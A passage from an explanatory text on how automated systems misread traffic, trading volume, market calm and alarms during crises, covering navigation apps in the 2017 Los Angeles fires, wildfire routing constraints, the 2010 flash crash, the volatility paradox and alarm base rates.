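Waze's spokeswoman, Chelsea Russo, replied that burning neighbourhoods would normally appear as off limits within an hour or two, and that the police were going by information from Wednesday morning. By Thursday Waze had marked about 110 road segments as closed and listed 16 shelters. Carrier Management (2017) later reported Russo's figure of about 150 segments and her comment that the speed of the fires had made it hard to keep up. Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) reported 443 closed segments and 22 shelters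 by Friday afternoon. These counts don't show how late each closure was, because the fires were also spreading. Waze told the press that "we believe the process worked as efficiently as it could". If so, the delay came from the process itself and would recur if Waze used the same process again.

It is less certain how much the lack of traffic influenced the apps' suggestions. Witnesses saw the apps suggest streets inside the fire zone and saw that the maps were missing closures, but nobody published how the programs had scored those streets. KPCC wrote only that the algorithm could have favored empty roads. In a motion on 8 December, city councilman Paul Koretz (2017) asserted that the apps had recommended evacuated streets "because the data indicated there was no traffic", but the motion cites no evidence from the apps.

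Another explanation fits the same observations. Waze had a reputation for preferring shorter routes to main roads, and residents near the 405 had complained for years about the cars it sent through their canyons. With the freeway shut and no closure marked in Bel Air, Waze might have suggested Bellagio Road even with its usual traffic. The complaint about the 405 doesn't settle the matter, since a closed freeway is empty too. An engineer with a log of how Waze scored routes that morning could replace the speeds on the empty streets with those of an ordinary Wednesday and see whether the route changed. A marked closure would have kept drivers out under either explanation, but a program that only gave less weight to speeds on unusually empty streets would have helped only if Koretz was right.

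Koretz also told City News Service that the diverted cars had congested streets that officials were clearing so that residents could get out and fire equipment could get in. Routing that minimizes only the driver's own travel time doesn't account for this harm, which can occur even if the driver gets through safely.

### A route choice with numbers

Suppose a driver can cross the hills by a boulevard or by a canyon road. The invented figures below are the minutes a routing program assigns to each. In every row after the first, a fire has closed the freeway and emptied the canyon, but the program still uses the canyon's usual driving time.

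| Situation | Boulevard | Canyon road | Program picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 20 | 24 | Boulevard |
| Fire, no penalty | 55 | 24 | Canyon road |
| Fire, 15-minute penalty on the canyon | 55 | 39 | Canyon road |
| Fire, 40-minute penalty on the canyon | 55 | 64 | Boulevard |
| Boulevard slows further, 40-minute penalty | 80 | 64 | Canyon road |
| Boulevard slows further, canyon forbidden | 80 | Not available | Boulevard |

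If the program adds a penalty of k minutes to the canyon's 24-minute travel time, it picks the canyon whenever the boulevard takes more than 24 + k minutes. The fire pushes traffic on to the boulevard, so any fixed penalty becomes less effective as the emergency grows. The penalty also adds to the boulevard's delay, because each driver it keeps out of the canyon slows the boulevard for the next one. A hard constraint removes the canyon from the options, so no delay elsewhere can make the program pick it.

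A penalty that reflected the danger would be far larger. With the earlier illustrative crisis risks, 0.2 on the empty canyon road and 0.02 on the busy one, the canyon's extra risk is 0.18 if the fire is certain. For a driver who would accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of serious harm to save a minute, the right penalty is then 180,000 minutes, or about four months. The agent in the earlier example put the chance of a crisis at only 1 in 560 after seeing the empty road. At that chance, a possible crisis adds 0.18 ÷ 560, or about 0.00032, to the canyon's extra risk. Subtracting the 0.0001 by which the canyon is safer in normal times leaves about 0.00022, so the penalty should still be about 220 minutes. This driver would accept an extra risk of only 0.000031 for the canyon's 31-minute advantage. Adding back the 0.0001 raises the acceptable extra risk from a crisis to 0.000131, which the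 canyon exceeds once the chance of a crisis passes about 1 in 1,400.

A penalty can work in principle, but the service would need to know the chance of a fire and the rate of harm on each street. A hard constraint requires only a boundary and someone with the authority to draw it.

The choice between a hard constraint and a very large penalty matters most when every route crosses the dangerous area. The constraint leaves the driver with no route, while the penalty still produces the route with the least exposure. Fleeing residents face this problem as soon as they set out, because they live inside the forbidden area. A sensible rule would forbid routes that enter the area and allow routes that lead out of it.

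### How the remedies fail

#### Official closures

A closure works as a hard constraint once it is on the map, so its main weakness is the delay in getting it there. In *Create and Manage Crisis Events & Road Closures*, Waze asks a volunteer editor, usually a senior one, to draw the affected area, add the closed segments and submit the event to Waze staff for final review. These checks help prevent false closures, which could block someone's way out. But they depend on local editors, and Waze warns in its plan for the largest disasters that these editors may be incapacitated, so that volunteers from other regions have to take over.

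The delay can also start with the authorities, since a navigation service can't pass on an order that officials haven't given. An outside review for Los Angeles County found that a lack of resources and outdated alert policies delayed evacuation warnings in the January 2025 fires, according to the Associated Press's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources, report says* (2025).

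#### Drivers' reports

Drivers' reports can arrive faster than official closure notices, but only where there are drivers with working phones. During storms in February 2017, commuters on California's Highway 17 found that navigation apps missed closures and showed normal driving times over the mountains. Waze sent one commuter onto a road under two feet of water. Katia Obraczka, a computer engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, explained in Inside Science's *When the ‘Magic’ of Navigation Systems Fail* (2017) that where phone service is patchy or jammed, reports never reach the server, and hours can pass before the problem registers. Alarm monitoring also misses reports from the worst-hit places.

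Old reports cause the opposite problem. In October 2026, Google Maps users found crash and hazard reports staying on the map for hours or days, apparently in only some parts of the United States. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, explains that a report normally expires if no other user confirms it. On an evacuated street, this rule could do harm even when it works properly, because a true report of fire would expire with nobody left to confirm it. Designers could keep reports of severe hazards until somebody confirms that the road is clear, though this would leave more outdated warnings on the map.

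#### Fire perimeters and evacuation zones

A service can block routes through the area inside a fire's perimeter without waiting for anyone to close individual streets. But the mapped perimeter may be badly misplaced. Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas* says that the company's satellite-based maps have a resolution of around 4 to 6 kilometres and that it refreshes them up to once an hour. It warns that satellites may miss fires in grass, and that the red boundary is not an evacuation zone.

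A safety margin around a fire's mapped perimeter can exclude many usable roads when the map is imprecise. Suppose a fire fills a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre and its mapped edge could be off by 5 kilometres. To be sure of covering the fire, the service would have to exclude a circle with a radius of 6 kilometres, which has 36 times the area. In a city, this could rule out most of the roads that evacuees need. Evacuation zones are a better basis for routing because officials draw them around streets and homes with escape in mind, but a late evacuation order also delays the routing change.

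#### Suspending routing by hand

A company could also stop giving directions in a district until it knows more. This needs no accurate boundary and would stop the app from sending outsiders into a burning neighbourhood. But it would leave evacuees without directions on unfamiliar roads, and someone would still have to decide early enough to suspend them. Waze says, in answer to a question about emergency crews who use the app, that it doesn't block any navigation, even into an evacuation zone. Suspension makes most sense for through traffic during the first hour or two, before the closures arrive.

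### A system that treats danger zones as forbidden

*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, a phone app that uses hard constraints throughout. The app is intended mainly for the roughly 26 million people in the United States with limited English, because authorities send more than 80% of emergency messages only in English. A large language model chatbot answers in the user's language, and a separate routing program finds the way to a shelter.

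BEACON gets fire perimeters and evacuation orders from Watch Duty, a nonprofit whose staff and volunteers follow emergency radio, aircraft reports and local agencies. This information is a good check on traffic data because it doesn't depend on anyone driving down the street. The app combines the perimeters, evacuation areas and any reported hazards into one forbidden region. OpenRouteService, a routing program, treats that region as a hard constraint and looks for the shortest path around it to a shelter.

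BEACON also uses wind gusts, air dryness, soil moisture and snow to score the weather's potential for fire. Doubling the gust speed multiplies the score by about 2.8. The app discards any route with too much of its length in high-scoring areas. But it averages the score over squares about 27 kilometres wide, so this check is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring canyons.

If the user wants to pick somebody up on the way and no permitted route allows it, BEACON drops the stop and tells the user. If it can't find a route to any shelter, it sends a notification and the chatbot tells the user to call 911. This is better than relaxing the route constraint without telling the user, although calling 911 only helps if somebody is free to answer.

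Kulkarni and colleagues ran small tests using data on nine Colorado fires from July to September 2025, each of which burned more than 1,000 acres, and reported qualitative observations. Given the perimeter of a fire near Montrose County, BEACON's routes consistently avoided every active fire polygon, while commercial routing services returned paths through areas that the researchers had asked them to exclude. This confirms that the constraint works when the map is right. The researchers did not try the app in a live evacuation, measure how often it fails, or compare its routes with where the fire went.

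Kulkarni and colleagues' account has three gaps that would worry an auditor. They tested several failures, including an unreachable memory store and an unsupported language, but don't list losing the fire data among them. If the system treats an empty response from Watch Duty as "no fires", the forbidden region disappears when the user most needs it. They also don't explain how the router treats a user who is already inside an evacuation area, which the constraint forbids. And they don't describe using live traffic data, so the shortest permitted route could be badly congested.

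### What the main apps do now

Complaints continued after 2017. ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reported that apps had again sent drivers where they shouldn't go during the Getty and Palisades fires of 2019. The companies have since added or extended several emergency features, mostly warnings.

Waze can now route drivers around an evacuation zone. If officials supply the boundary before the emergency, Waze avoids the zone by default while the order is active, even when the detour takes longer. If the boundary arrives during the crisis, Waze may keep sending drivers through the zone until it updates the map. Drivers can still choose a route through the zone unless Waze has marked the roads as closed. In an undated list, the company names New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach, but not Los Angeles, as places that supply boundaries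 in advance.

Waze shows its evacuation warning only if the driver's destination is inside the zone, according to its *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification*. A driver whose route only crosses the zone, like the people trying to get around the 405 in 2017, gets no message. The same limit applies to Waze's alerts for floods and heavy smoke.

Google Maps comes closer to covering that case. It alerts drivers who select a route into an area affected by a wildfire, flood, earthquake or tropical storm. Google (2019) promised when announcing these warnings to route drivers away from the area "when possible", which is weaker than a hard constraint. Since 2020 the app has also warned people approaching an active fire. A 2021 test version of Apple Maps added flood warnings and offered routes avoiding the flooded road, according to MacRumors' *Maps in iOS 15 Now Factors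 Weather Warnings into Suggested Routes* (2021).

Waze's preparations also have weak points. Its staff run drills with partner agencies, but Waze's *Partners Crisis Response Drills* specifies that the drills include no real road closures, to avoid disrupting traffic. They therefore practise the paperwork and notifications without showing whether cars would change course. Waze also judges the scale of a crisis partly by the number of its users in the affected area. If staff count them after people have fled, a successful evacuation will make the crisis look smaller. Staff could avoid this by using the number of users on an ordinary day.

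### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

The Palisades and Eaton fires, which killed 31 people, tested these features on a much larger scale. Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* reports closures on about 5,000 road segments, which affected 177,500 drives, and 195 evacuation zones that 17,100 drivers viewed. There were more than ten times as many closures as in the 2017 fires. These company figures don't show how soon each closure appeared or how many drivers the app had already sent into danger.

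More than 2.5 million people used Watch Duty that week to follow the fires. In *Fire tracking App Used by Millions Expands to Help Monitor Dangerous Floods* (Aoun Angueira, 2026), a Malibu fire brigade captain said it had been vital, especially because some areas received little or no official warning. The service began covering floods in June 2026.

The crowded roads were the dangerous ones for people leaving Pacific Palisades. *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups*, from the University of Maryland, describes an analysis of location data from connected vehicles. Two hours after the first report of smoke, traffic through Temescal Canyon had slowed to 9 miles an hour, and over the next two hours it slowed to 6. At 3:15 p.m., traffic stopped on part of Sunset Boulevard. People abandoned their cars and fled on foot, and bulldozers later had to push the cars aside to let emergency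 crews through. Evacuees had an easier time in Altadena, where a grid of streets gave them more ways out.

The same road can be jammed while people escape and empty an hour later, and it may be dangerous throughout. Reversing the usual rule so that the agent prefers busy roads during a fire would send drivers into the jam. While people are escaping, an empty road leading away from the fire is what they need. The agent has to know where the fire is and which way the road leads, and it can't infer either of these from traffic levels.

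Traffic data can still hint that people are leaving. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of Facebook users in squares about 2.4 kilometres wide with the usual number. If a square normally has 1,000 users and now has 300, the study counts 70% as having evacuated. A navigation company could make a similar comparison with its own users and treat a sudden fall as a reason to look for a fire, though a failed phone network would produce the same fall. The company would need to use smaller areas and shorter periods, because one square can contain both a burning canyon and a safe boulevard, and the study's main estimate covers eight hours of the day after the fires began.

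A square that stays full may also be dangerous. Jiang and colleagues found that people close to the fires left earlier, but that late or night-time orders led fewer people to leave and delayed those who did. They also identified severely damaged places that few people had left. An agent that looked for danger only in empty squares would have missed those places.

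## Trading when volume and calm stop indicating safety

A busy market can mislead a trading program, much as an empty road can mislead a navigation program during a wildfire. On 6 May 2010, a program selling US stock index futures sold faster as trading volume rose, even though buyers were disappearing. Calm markets can also mislead, but over years. When prices barely move, banks and investors borrow more, and the debt makes the next fall in prices more dangerous.

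### Why volume normally indicates liquidity

*Volume* is the number of shares or contracts that change hands in a given period. *Market depth* is the quantity of orders waiting on an exchange at prices near the current one. *Liquidity* is how easily someone can trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Sellers can't measure liquidity directly before selling, so they often use volume as a proxy.

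High trading volume is usually a good sign that a market can absorb a large sale. A busy market tends to have many willing buyers, and a seller who makes up a small share of the trading usually has little effect on the price. An investor with a lot to sell can therefore give a program a participation rate, which sets its sales at a share of total volume, such as 9%. The program then sells faster when the market is busier.

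But volume counts past trades, so it can be high even when few people still want to buy. If one firm sells 100 contracts to a second, which sells them to a third, which sells them to a fourth, the volume is 300, and the fourth firm may be looking for a buyer too. Depth, which measures waiting orders, is closer to what the seller needs to know, although traders can cancel those orders at any moment.

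### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves in case it falls.

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September. According to the summary in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors were already nervous about European government debt. By early afternoon, orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading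 volume, regardless of price or time.

The regulators didn't name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. Within the previous year, it had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand, which took five hours. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

| Time (p.m., Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs buy |
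| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading |
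| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long. The regulators compared the firms' rapid resale of the same contracts to a game of hot potato.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in the little over 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*. Across the whole episode, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. Most of the fall came in the last three and a half minutes before the pause, when the E-mini lost nearly 5%, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*.

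Volume and depth therefore gave opposite readings. Trading was far busier than usual, but the market had lost more than 99% of the buy orders it had in the morning.

Another common measure of liquidity, the bid-ask spread, gave little warning. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owns the exchange, testified to the Senate that for most of that hour the spread was one tick, the smallest possible price change. Then the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of 1,100 contracts, and the spread widened to 26 ticks for less than a millisecond. Duffy had an interest in showing that the exchange had worked well, and FIA, a futures industry association, reported that CFTC staff found wider spreads between 2:30 and 3:00. Even a one-tick spread shows only that somebody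 will buy at least one contract at a nearby price.

For a few minutes, then, volume seems to have reversed its meaning, because the heaviest trading came when the fewest buyers were waiting. But heavy trading isn't a general sign of danger. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Trading built up at a similar rate on both days, and prices followed a similar path in the afternoon, apart from the crash and rebound on 6 May. A program that stopped selling whenever volume was high would have stopped on both days.

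The trouble also spread to individual shares, where another kind of automatic order, the stop-loss, made it worse. A stop-loss order sells a share once its price falls to a set level. An investor who places one takes a lower price as a sign that the share is losing value, but that afternoon it often meant only that buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

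### How a program can respond to its own volume

The regulators' account implies a feedback loop. The program sold contracts to high-frequency traders, who passed them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster and gave them more contracts to pass around.

A simple formula shows how strong this effect could be. Let r be the number of contracts the program sells each minute, m the number of times other traders resell each of them, and V0 all other volume per minute. Total volume is V0 + (1 + m)r. A program that sells 9% of the total settles at a rate where

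r = 0.09 × (V0 + (1 + m)r)

and solving for r gives

r = 0.09·V0 / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

The next table uses an invented V0 of 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Resales of each contract (m) | Program's selling rate per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10,990 |
| 5 | 1,960 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 1,000,000 |

The program sells 9% of the volume in every row, so its share of the market always looks modest. But other trading is the same in every row, and the resales add no buyers who want to keep the contracts. When m exceeds about 10.1, the denominator becomes negative and there is no steady rate, so the program would sell faster every minute until it ran out of contracts.

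The program also takes time to reach its steady rate, because it responds to the previous minute's trading volume. Each minute it sells 900 contracts plus 0.09(1 + m) times its sales in the minute before, where m is the number of resales. With ten resales, it sells 900 contracts in the first minute, about 1,800 in the second and about 11,000 in the thirteenth, when it finishes an order of 75,000, still far below its steady rate of 90,000 a minute. With five resales, it comes close to its steady rate within about five minutes and has sold only about 23,000 contracts after thirteen.

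The formula leaves out several things that mattered on the day. Other volume doesn't stay constant in a panic, and m changes as traders reach the limits of what they are willing to hold. Some resales take longer than a minute. Most importantly, the formula omits price. A lower price may attract buyers who keep their contracts, which lowers m, or it may frighten them away.

Fast selling does not always mean a falling price either. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The number of willing buyers must have mattered at least as much as the speed of selling.

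A designer could therefore limit the program by depth as well as by volume. For example, the designer could cap sales each minute at 10% of the contracts that buyers are currently waiting for. The limit would be 4,800 contracts a minute with $2.65 billion of buy orders, or about 48,000 contracts, but only 105 with 1,050 contracts. However, the fund was selling to protect itself from a falling market, and a slower sale would have left it exposed for longer.

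Traders can also fake depth. US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of placing large E-mini sell orders that he didn't intend to fill, and of contributing to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that sell orders far from the current price built up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the accusation. But such orders had almost no relation to later price changes, so they think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. A program that limits its sales by depth should count only orders close to the current price, and even those can disappear before it trades.

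### What caused the crash

Three days after the official report appeared, the finance professor Varma objected in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the regulators had asserted the volume feedback without demonstrating it. Varma called it "pure speculation" and wanted to see it reproduced in a simulation or by some other sound method. The trouble seemed to start once the fund had sold about 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million, which Varma didn't consider an outlandishly large trade. The regulators could have compared that day with earlier days on which somebody sold a few thousand contracts quickly.

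The objection is serious because the report showed that volume surged and that the fund's program kept selling, but not that the surge made the crash worse. To show that, researchers would have to work out what the price would have done if the program had sold at a fixed rate. That depends on how thousands of other traders would have reacted, and Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers have no access to the programs those traders were using.

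Aldrich and colleagues later built a simulation of the kind Varma wanted. In it, large sell orders like the fund's could produce a flash crash in that day's unsettled conditions, even without news about companies or the economy. This supports the regulators' broader account, but Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other models could also explain the fall. Showing that a large order could cause a crash is also easier than showing that the 9% rule made this one worse.

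CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputed that the order was large, pointing out that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Both comparisons use volume, the proxy that had become unreliable. The order was very large compared with depth, since it was worth $4.1 billion, over one and a half times the value of all the buy orders waiting in the early afternoon.

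#### The role of high-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account made it. In the version of their paper accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and position size. They classed 16 very active accounts with small positions as high-frequency traders, and less active accounts with small positions as market makers.

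Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could absorb much of the selling. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors were buying. A third group, which probably included arbitrageurs who bought E-minis while selling shares, took most of the difference.

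Kirilenko and colleagues measured how traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second. For high-frequency traders, the relationship was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, but for market makers it changed.

In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. These firms often bought or sold the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moved. On a calm day this speeds up price changes slightly without pushing the market in either direction. On 6 May the price was already falling for lack of buyers, and the same behaviour used up the remaining buy orders faster. A detector that watched these firms for unusual behaviour would have found nothing, because they were trading as usual in a market that had changed.

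#### A broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a different explanation in *The Flash Crash*. Investors can trade the S&P 500 through E-minis in Chicago or through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur can buy E-minis, sell SPY and keep the difference. This trade connects E-mini sellers to SPY buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the connection broke down, so the fund that was selling E-minis had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. They call their evidence "suggestive".

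According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the same research found that price differences between markets widened before the price dropped, and that the fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown. In a separate summary, Menkveld (2017) proposes treating unusually large price differences as a warning that arbitrage has weakened.

Such a warning would help corroborate other signals, because high-frequency traders who resell E-minis to one another raise volume without bringing E-mini and SPY prices into line. But delayed price data can cause a false alarm. Aldrich and colleagues found that the delay in one public feed's reports of SPY trades grew from about the time the crash began until it reached 90 seconds. A program comparing current E-mini prices with that feed would have measured a large gap even if the two markets agreed, so it should check the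 age of each price before comparing them.

The regulators' account and the broken-link account partly overlap. Arbitrageurs told the regulators that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY during the steepest part of the fall, so the link had not failed completely. But the arbitrageurs bought much of what the fund sold, and if they had slowed down, the E-mini would have had few other buyers.

#### What order-book simulations add

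It is tempting to conclude that markets crash because firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdraw their orders. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II*, tested this in a simulated exchange. Its liquidity providers place orders around a reference price, a mixture of the asset's underlying value f and its current price p:

reference price = a × f + (1 − a) × p

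When a is 1, the providers base their orders on the underlying value and ignore the current price, so their orders pull the price back up if it falls too low. When a is 0, they follow the price wherever it goes.

Novotny linked a stressed market to a calm one and made the firms that served both withdraw from the calm one. In one test, a firm cut its orders there by 64% and more than doubled its spread. In another, the number of active firms fell from ten to about six or seven. With the parameter *a* at 1, the calm market had fewer orders but no crisis. Lowering *a* did far more harm. In a market that also contained indebted traders, reducing it from 1 to 0 raised the share of time with no buy orders or no sell orders from zero to about 30%.

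These results weaken the idea that withdrawal alone causes a crash, and they fit the finding that high-frequency traders kept trading on 6 May. They are less helpful in explaining how stress spreads, because it never passed from one simulated market to the other, whereas the E-mini's fall did reach SPY and individual shares. Novotny's simulated prices also drifted up as often as down once a was low, so the model describes a shortage of orders rather than a crash.

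The dispute has limited importance for someone designing a selling program. The trading records show that volume rose while buy orders ran out, and this is true whether the main cause was the size of the order, the 9% rule or weak arbitrage.

### When calm precedes a crisis

*Volatility* measures how much prices move, usually as the standard deviation of returns over some period. Banks and trading firms use low volatility to decide how much risk they can take.

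Suppose a firm has $10 million of its own money and borrows the rest of what it invests. Its rule is that a monthly loss of two standard deviations must not exceed $10 million. If volatility is 5% a month, two standard deviations is 10%, so the firm can hold $100 million in assets. If volatility falls to 2.5%, it can hold $200 million.

Now prices fall by 6%. The firm with $100 million in assets loses $6 million and survives. The firm with $200 million loses $12 million, more than its capital. Even if prices fall by less, the rule requires the firm to sell at least half its assets if the fall raises volatility back to 5%. If many firms follow similar rules, they sell at the same time and push prices down further.

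Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov described this problem in a 2014 model and called it the volatility paradox. When risk from outside the financial system is low, firms borrow more and hold less capital to absorb losses. A moderate shock can then force them all to sell, so a calmer environment can make a crisis more likely. The economist Hyman Minsky made a similar argument in the 1970s, which people often sum up as "stability is destabilizing".

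Unlike an empty road in an evacuated area, a calm market is some evidence of safety in the short run. Volatility tends to persist over short periods, so a quiet market today suggests small price movements tomorrow. But the same reading can be reassuring about the next week and worrying about the next five years, so a trader who relies on it may be right almost every day until a crisis.

#### Two centuries of evidence

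Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on 60 countries, using records that cover up to 211 years per country and include 259 banking crises. They measured each country's yearly volatility as the standard deviation of 12 monthly inflation-adjusted stock market returns. They ended each year's measurement in June to reduce the chance that turmoil from the next year's crisis would affect it.

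What counts as low volatility differs between countries and periods, so the study compared each year's volatility with a trend calculated only from earlier data. A policymaker at the time could, in principle, have made the same comparison. The study measured deviations above and below the trend separately.

Long periods of low volatility predicted banking crises, but the overall level of volatility did not. The effect was largest when the calm lasted five years, in which case a 1% fall in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01% increase in the probability of a crisis.

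Danielsson and colleagues also tested whether borrowing connects calm to crisis. Using data from 37 countries since the 1960s, they found that long calm periods led to excessive lending. In 31 countries since the 1980s, financial firms borrowed more relative to their own money after periods of low volatility, even when the researchers accounted for the growth in lending. These records start too late to show whether the same mechanism was at work in the nineteenth century, when stock markets mattered much less. The link between volatility and crises grew stronger over time, as one would expect if it depends on large financial markets.

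In a 2016 version of the work, Danielsson and colleagues report that both unusually high and unusually low volatility make stock market crises more likely. An agent that reversed its old rule and took more risk when volatility was unusually high would therefore still be taking more risk when a crisis was more likely.

#### Why low volatility is a poor timing signal

Danielsson and colleagues call low volatility a reliable crisis indicator for policymakers, but it may still be nearly useless for deciding when to sell.

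The main difficulty is that crises are rare. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or a 2.7% chance each year. Even if a long calm doubled that to 5.4%, which is a generous assumption, the chance of getting through the next five years without a crisis would still be about 76%. An investor who sold everything at the first sign of a long calm would usually give up years of returns without avoiding a crisis.

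The measurements are also too coarse for a trader. They give one volatility figure a year, and the crisis records show only the year each crisis began. A long calm also lowers the trend, so the same low volatility gradually looks less unusual even though debts may still be growing.

A regulator can use such a weak signal more easily, because it can ask banks to keep a larger cushion for several years without guessing the month of a crisis. A trading agent can do something similar by adjusting the size of its positions instead of trying to predict when to leave the market.

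#### Watching the cushion

A second study by the same researcher, Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, suggests what the agent should measure. Some of the simulated traders borrow to buy an asset, and each must sell if its own money falls below a minimum share of the asset's value, called the maintenance margin. If λ is the value of the asset divided by the trader's own money and M is the maintenance margin, the price can fall by a fraction B before the first forced sale:

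B = (1/λ − M) / (1 − M)

We can derive this for an asset that starts at $1. The trader starts with 1/λ of their own money. After the price falls by B, the trader has 1/λ − B left and the asset is worth 1 − B. The forced sale begins when the ratio of these, (1/λ − B)/(1 − B), equals M.

With a maintenance margin of 10%, a trader whose assets are five times its own money can withstand an 11% fall. If the trader goes up to eight times because the market is calm, that cushion shrinks to 2.8%. The E-mini's 5.1% fall in 2010 would have forced a sale at eight times but not at five. Lenders can also shrink the cushion by raising the maintenance margin. In Novotny's simulations, the size of the cushion largely determined when crises began, whether the trader's borrowing or the lender's margin had changed it.

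Crises arose in these simulations without any outside shock, but only when liquidity providers gave almost no weight to the underlying value and enough other traders followed recent price movements. When the providers relied entirely on the underlying value, traders with eightfold leverage never had to sell. Crises also became more likely gradually, so an agent shouldn't count on finding a clear limit below which debt is safe.

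Novotny's model supports only part of the volatility paradox. The simulations can't show that calm leads to borrowing, because Novotny chose how much the traders borrowed. Danielsson and colleagues found the evidence for that link in lending and debt records.

The cushion plays the same role as the reserve that runs out in an exhausted asthma patient. An agent can calculate its own cushion exactly, but it usually has to estimate other firms' cushions from lending and debt figures that arrive months late. It can still avoid adding to the problem by basing its limits on the higher of current and long-run volatility. In the earlier example, the firm would keep using 5% after volatility fell to 2.5%, so its assets would stay at $100 million. It would earn about half as much as a bolder competitor for as long as the calm lasted, which could be many years.

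## Reading alarms when there are too many, and when there are none

In an emergency, both alarms and silence can mislead the people who run power grids, hospital wards and computer networks, along with the automated agents that help them. They usually take an alarm as a sign of trouble and silence as a sign that all is well. But people who hear false alarms all day learn to ignore them, and that habit becomes dangerous when real faults multiply. Silence can even reverse its meaning, because the emergency may have stopped the alarms from reaching anyone.

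### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and also sounds in 5% of normal cases. The share of alarms that signal real faults depends on how common faults are. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases.

| | Faults in 1 case in 1,000 | Faults in 1 case in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 100 | 20,000 |
| True alarms | 99 | 19,800 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,000 |
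| Share of alarms that are right | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| Chance of a fault when the alarm is silent | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 380 |

The alarm's meaning hasn't reversed, because a changed base rate can't reverse a signal by itself. In both columns, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, but those odds start much higher in the crisis.

The danger is that people learn to ignore alarms in normal times and may keep ignoring them in an emergency. Suppose missing a fault costs 30 times as much as checking an alarm, so that checking is worthwhile if more than 1 alarm in 30 is real. In the first column, only about 1 in 51 is real, so ignoring alarms costs less than checking them, and people learn from experience to ignore them. In the second column, ignoring an alarm costs about 25 times as much as checking it. Checking becomes the better policy once faults affect more than about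 1 case in 575, long before they affect 1 in 5. An automated agent trained on records of normal operation would also learn to ignore alarms.

More precise alarms would help, but when faults affect 1 case in 1,000, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% to make even half the alarms right. However, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related work to very low thresholds, which designers choose so that alarms miss few critical events.

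### Alarm loads in hospitals

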